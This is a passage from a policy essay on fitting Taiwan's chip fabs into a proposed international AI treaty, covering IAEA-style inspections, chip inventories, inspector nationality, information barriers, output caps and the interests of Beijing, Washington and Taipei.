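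An entity clause gave Taiwan a real say in Pacific fishing. It would give Taiwan much less influence under the MIRI draft, where the Executive Council holds nearly all the power and ordinary parties have little to vote on. Taiwan would mainly gain better access to supplies. A three-party agreement could provide the same access without requiring Beijing to accept Taiwan as a participant in the treaty.

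The best arrangement probably combines three instruments. The treaty would authorise its director-general to make agreements with whoever is responsible for a listed factory. A three-party agreement would set out Taipei's and Washington's promises, and a contract with TSMC would settle practical matters such as access to clean rooms and compensation for leaked secrets.

### A three-party agreement for chips

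The nuclear agreement in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement* (1972) is a good starting point for a chip agreement, though it would need several changes. The two sides' unofficial embassies could sign the chip agreement, as they signed the February trade agreement. Because Beijing could veto the treaty body's signature, the agreement's full text should be an annex to the treaty. Beijing would then approve both at once, and the council would not have to vote on Taiwan later. Beijing could sign the treaty one day and Taipei could sign its agreement the next, as with their admission to the WTO.

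Taipei would promise that every AI chip leaving a listed site is counted, and Washington would promise that chips from Taiwan go only to declared data centres. These promises would replace the nuclear agreement's promises about military use. Beijing would care a great deal about Washington's promise because American companies buy most of the chips.

An annex to the agreement would list each factory by address, starting with Fab 18 in Tainan, the 2 nm fabs in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, and the CoWoS packaging plants. If the agreement copied the nuclear rule on moving listed items, TSMC could have sent Sophgo's order of dies only to a packaging plant that inspectors had accepted.

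**Inventory.** Plutonium comes under the nuclear agreement as soon as a reactor produces it, but a die takes about three months to make and has no such obvious starting point. Inspectors could count wafers until the electrical test and then enter every die in the inventory, including the faulty ones. The inventory would list working dies, finished chips, scrap awaiting destruction, and exempt products such as phone processors. Exempt products should stay on the list, as exempt nuclear material does, so that nobody can hide AI chips among them.

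The IAEA sends both governments a copy of the inventory every year, or at two weeks' notice if either asks. A chip inventory would need daily updates. Taipei should receive all the information about its own factories that Washington and Beijing receive, which the MIRI draft does not guarantee.

The nuclear agreement refers to items "within the jurisdiction of the Government of the Republic of China", wording that Beijing would not accept today. A chip agreement could instead refer to "the sites listed in the annex" and "the authorities that control entry to them". It could add that these terms apply only for the purposes of the agreement and do not affect any claim to sovereignty.

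When the IAEA revises its inspection rules, the revision applies to Taiwan only if the two governments ask for it. The rules of an AI treaty would need to change faster. Taipei could accept new technical rules automatically, as long as they also applied to plants in Arizona and to the Chinese foundry SMIC.

The treaty body would give Taipei a deadline to correct a breach and could stop shipments from the site in the meantime. Arbitrators rather than the council would settle disputes, because both governments on the council have rival factories. The inspectors' count would stand until the arbitrators ruled.

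**Withdrawal.** Any party can leave the nuclear agreement at six months' notice. The MIRI draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and then surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. For Taiwan, that would mean dismantling TSMC. Taipei could more reasonably accept that, if it left, chips already in the inventory would stay there and other governments could stop supplying its fabs.

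The fallback needs the biggest change, because Beijing would not accept the return of inspection rights to the United States alone. The halt to production in the MIRI draft would be expensive and could punish Taiwan for a crisis that China had caused. Stopping shipments would do less damage:

1. If inspectors had to leave, TSMC would keep making chips but lock them in a sealed store, while cameras and counters kept recording. At the average rate for 2026, a week's output would be about 600,000 H100-equivalents.
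2. If the inspectors could not return, TSMC would ship only to ports abroad where other inspectors could check the chips against those records.
3. If the instruments failed as well, memory makers would stop sending high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Taiwan, and parties would refuse to import chips made after the failure.

The treaty should bar a government that has forced the inspectors out from citing their absence as grounds for penalties or military action. That clause would be hard to enforce against China but would at least deny it a legal excuse.

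### Who would inspect the fabs

The nationality of the inspectors is likely to be the hardest point to agree on. The MIRI draft makes the treaty body responsible for inspecting fabs, but elsewhere Scher and colleagues rely on American and Chinese officials. These officials would approve medium-sized training runs and serve as auditors inside selected organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research. TSMC could be one of these organisations, because the draft restricts work on better AI chips.

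Taipei has good reasons to keep Chinese officials out of TSMC's fabs. An inspector who visited often would learn where power, gas and water enter each fab and which machines would be hardest to replace, which would help anyone planning sabotage or an attack. The inspector would also learn about TSMC's methods, which would help SMIC.

The nuclear agreement contains a partial solution. Under the IAEA rules it adopts, the agency proposes each inspector by name and nationality, and the government may refuse. Governments can abuse this right, as Iran did in 2023 when it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. The MIRI draft has a similar rule for special inspections: both the inspected party and the party that requested the inspection must approve the team.

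If Taipei refused Chinese inspectors, Beijing would probably refuse American ones at SMIC. The treaty could avoid this dispute by barring Chinese and American officials from inspection teams at all chip factories, including those in Arizona. Beijing would then be accepting a general rule rather than a special exclusion from Taiwan.

Someone would still have to choose the third countries. Under the Korean armistice of 1953, the United Nations side nominated Sweden and Switzerland to help supervise the truce, and the communist side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. South Korea, which had not signed the armistice, regarded the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors as spies. The UN Command removed the inspection teams from the South in 1956. Taipei would need a say in the choice from the beginning, or inspectors at TSMC could also be distrusted and removed.

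Third-country inspectors would solve only part of the problem. The draft requires the treaty body to pass everything it receives to Beijing, so the body should receive less information. The IAEA already relies on sealed instruments for much of its work. Scher and colleagues quote figures of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals around the world.

An instrument in a fab could check the factory's records and report only the result. In the earlier example of 1,000 wafers, it would confirm that the die counts matched and report the 20,370 finished B300s. Beijing would learn how many chips to look for but not TSMC's yield. Arms control specialists call such a device an information barrier. Britain and Norway built a prototype to check whether a container held a nuclear warhead without revealing the warhead's design.

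Each side would worry that the other had tampered with the device. One remedy is to build many identical copies and let each government pick some at random to take apart before the rest go into use. Nobody has used such a device in a working chip factory, so it would need a long trial.

Chinese inspectors could also count chips outside Taiwan. They would need access to American data centres under the treaty anyway, and TSMC sells nearly all its chips to foreign customers. The 7,100 random checks a year could all take place outside Taiwan, and they would probably reveal the loss of 10,000 registered chips. Border checks would also help, as long as the chips travelled in sealed containers that inspectors could match to TSMC's records.

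Import checks would miss chips stolen before registration. Inspectors could narrow this gap by counting the HBM that plants in South Korea deliver. If far fewer chips arrived abroad than those deliveries could supply, they would know something was wrong. This method would not catch chips without HBM, and the count would leave out the HBM that Micron makes in Taiwan.

With third-country teams inside the fabs and Chinese inspectors at both ends of the supply chain, Beijing would probably notice a diversion of tens of thousands of chips but might miss a few hundred. That level of detection might satisfy Beijing in a treaty aimed at large training runs, but not in one that tried to control every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

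### A council without Taiwan

Taiwan would have no vote on the rules its factories had to follow. Scher and colleagues would allow the Executive Council to add members, including states with special leverage over AI development. Taiwan has more of this leverage than almost anyone, but Beijing could veto its membership. The council may also invite other parties to join its discussions, and all parties may attend a review conference every three years, but Taiwan would qualify for neither because it would not be a party.

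Exclusion from the Research Controls division might be more damaging. Each party sends a representative to this office, which would decide what counts as forbidden research. It could stop TSMC from developing its next process, and Taiwan would have no representative there.

Taiwan's role in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) is a model for a partial remedy. Taiwan is a member, but its president stays away from the summits to avoid a dispute. In November Taiwan sent Stan Shih, the founder of the computer maker Acer, who shook hands with Trump in Shenzhen, according to the Ukrainian outlet Obozrevatel. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, has represented Taiwan at several earlier summits. The treaty could have a committee for the operators of listed factories, where a similar envoy could speak for Taiwan. The treaty should require consultation with this committee before the rules for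 fabs are changed.

Taiwan would most need a voice if a treaty capped output. TSMC's revenue in 2025 was about $122 billion, equal to roughly 19% of Taiwan's goods exports and 14% of its GDP. TSMC's actual contribution to GDP was smaller, probably about a tenth, because GDP excludes the materials and services that a company buys.

Taiwan's economy is becoming more dependent on AI. Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs* reports that TSMC's sales rose by 51% in the third quarter of 2026 and that the company expected growth of 61% in the fourth. Central bank governor Yang Chin-long told lawmakers in July that AI had become a major driver of the economy while traditional industries lagged, according to The Standard's *Taiwan central bank chief warns of AI bubble risk*.

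A cap near the level needed to replace old chips would cut AI chip output to about a third of the 2026 projection. If AI chips provide 25% of TSMC's revenue, which is an assumption, the company would lose about $8 billion in revenue each quarter. Higher prices and orders for other chips would offset some of this loss, but Taiwan's server makers would lose business too.

The two governments on the council would have reason to make Taiwan bear most of the cut in output. Washington would want to keep the Arizona fabs busy, and Beijing would want to protect SMIC. Taipei should therefore insist that any cap reduce output at all listed sites by the same percentage.

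### What the three governments want

Beijing's public position on Taiwan became more demanding during 2026. When Trump visited in May, Xi asked for "prudence" over the island. At the White House in September, he also urged the United States to explicitly oppose Taiwan's independence, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese leader Xi's US visit delivers few breakthroughs* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) says Xi hoped Washington would "adhere to" this position, which implies that the United States already opposed independence. Taiwan's foreign ministry criticised Beijing's account, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence*.

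In Shenzhen in November, Xi told Trump to do the "right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks in relations, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). Beijing reported that Trump replied only that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* notes that this is Washington's long-standing wording and is weaker than the "opposes" Beijing wants. Beijing would surely have publicised a bigger concession, so Trump probably did not make one. None of the published accounts connects Taiwan's chip factories with an AI agreement.

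Beijing most fears that such an agreement would imply recognition of Taiwan. On 12 November Xi said reunification was certain and offered talks only on the principle that both sides belong to one China, Obozrevatel reported. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai told the state newspaper Global Times that the Taiwan question directly affects strategic stability between the two powers (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Beijing is therefore likely to seek a concession on Taiwan in return for any major deal on AI.

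Beijing also wants something from AI talks. In WVIA's *Trump and Xi meet at moment of global consequence* (2026), Rose Gottemoeller, a former NATO official who discusses nuclear issues with retired Chinese officers, said China had been trying to work out what controls it could agree on with the United States. Zhang Yun of Nanjing University said in the same report that China was interested in safety measures but that the two sides mistrusted each other's solutions. A reliable count of American AI chips would be very useful to Beijing, which has no other way to get one.

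Washington wants a secure supply of chips and control over who else gets them. A senior American diplomat said in June that advanced chips and AI infrastructure must stay in the hands of trusted partners, Focus Taiwan reported. A treaty would require Washington to share production data with the country it trusts least. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would also mean giving up America's lead in AI.

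Trump also treats support for Taiwan as something to bargain with. After his May visit, he said he was holding back a roughly $14 billion arms package and called it a "very good negotiating chip", according to Geo News' *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis* (2026). Some American allies and Republicans worried that he might weaken support for Taipei in return for economic gains.

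Taiwan's government wants the world to need its chips and to treat it as a partner. President Lai Ching-te said in June that the world's growing need for AI increased its need for a stable and reliable Taiwan, according to LatestLY's *Taiwan Indispensable to Global AI Development, Says President Lai* (2026). In January his vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said she hoped Taiwan and the United States could lead a high-tech supply chain for democracies, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Taiwan says it will lead ‘democratic’ high-tech supply chain with US* (2026). A treaty that limited AI and gave Beijing a veto would work against both goals. Taiwan's leaders are already uncomfortable about restricting the chip industry, which has made the island's stock market the world's fifth largest, The Business Times reported in June.

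Taiwan's parties disagree about how to deal with Beijing. Lai has offered talks on the basis of "parity and equality", but Beijing calls him a separatist and refuses to speak to him. The opposition Kuomintang (KMT) sent its deputy chairman to Beijing in February for an exchange that covered AI, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan must look to democracies, not China, for trade cooperation, president says*. If the KMT won the presidential election due in January 2028, its president could probably accept wording about China that Lai could not. But any Taiwanese president would find it hard to defend allowing Chinese inspectors inside TSMC.

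### Whether fear of AI would make a deal easier

If leaders in all three capitals believed that superintelligence could kill everyone, most of these objections would matter much less to them. Beijing tolerated nuclear inspections in Taiwan because it did not want Taiwan to have a bomb. An uncontrolled AI built with Taiwanese chips would threaten China no matter where the AI was located. Taipei would face the same danger and could hardly justify keeping inspectors out of its fabs to protect trade secrets. The United States might accept limits on its own companies if it could check that Chinese companies were obeying them too.

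Leaders are not yet that afraid. Xi speaks of keeping AI under human control, but he has not publicly offered to open Chinese fabs. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. A serious accident could change attitudes quickly, and diplomats could make the most of that change if they already had a usable text for Taiwan.

Fear would make Beijing more flexible about Taiwan's name, but it could also hurt Taiwan, because Washington would become more willing to compromise on Taiwan's interests. An American president who thought the treaty was a matter of survival might agree to "oppose" independence, delay arms sales or accept Chinese inspectors at TSMC if Beijing made that a condition, and Taipei would have little time to object.

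The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* suggests a less one-sided approach, arguing that Washington should use its dependence on Taiwanese chips to explain, to Beijing as well as at home, why Taiwan's stability matters. An inspection agreement could support that argument, because inspectors could not keep the treaty's count if a conflict forced them out. But Beijing might reply that Washington could best protect stability by no longer arming Taiwan.

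### Whether Taiwan could block a deal or lose from one

Taipei could delay a treaty by refusing to admit inspectors. Its legislature might also reject the agreement, especially if voters thought the great powers had imposed it. The fabs would then keep making chips that inspectors hadn't counted, and neither Washington nor Beijing could trust the treaty's figures.

Taipei probably could not hold out for long if both powers were determined. The MIRI Technical Governance Team counts Taiwan and the Netherlands as key players, but it also proposes penalties for countries that stay outside the treaty, including restrictions on raw materials and other inputs for AI chips and import bans on AI services. Cutting off TSMC's supplies would also deprive American companies of chips, but that would matter less if the treaty was going to limit their chips anyway. Taiwan's best protection would still be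 the damage that a cutoff would do to phone and computer makers.

The United States and China might also decide that they did not need Taiwan's AI chips. Making 11 million H100-equivalents a year, the amount allowed under the cap, would take about 268,000 wafers of H100s, or 22,000 a month. TSMC wants its Arizona site to process 100,000 wafers a month eventually. Once Arizona also has enough packaging capacity, it could supply the whole capped amount. Washington and Beijing could then ban AI chip production in Taiwan and avoid most of the dispute over Taiwan's status, since inspectors there would only have to check that the ban held.

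That would suit both powers better than it would suit Taiwan, which would lose its most valuable exports and part of America's reason to defend it. Taipei's bargaining position will therefore probably weaken once TSMC can package AI chips in Arizona, which it hopes to do before 2029. Before then, Taipei could ask for a guaranteed share of any capped output and a written American promise that the treaty does not change US policy on arms sales or sovereignty. It could also refuse to let inspectors in until both were in force.
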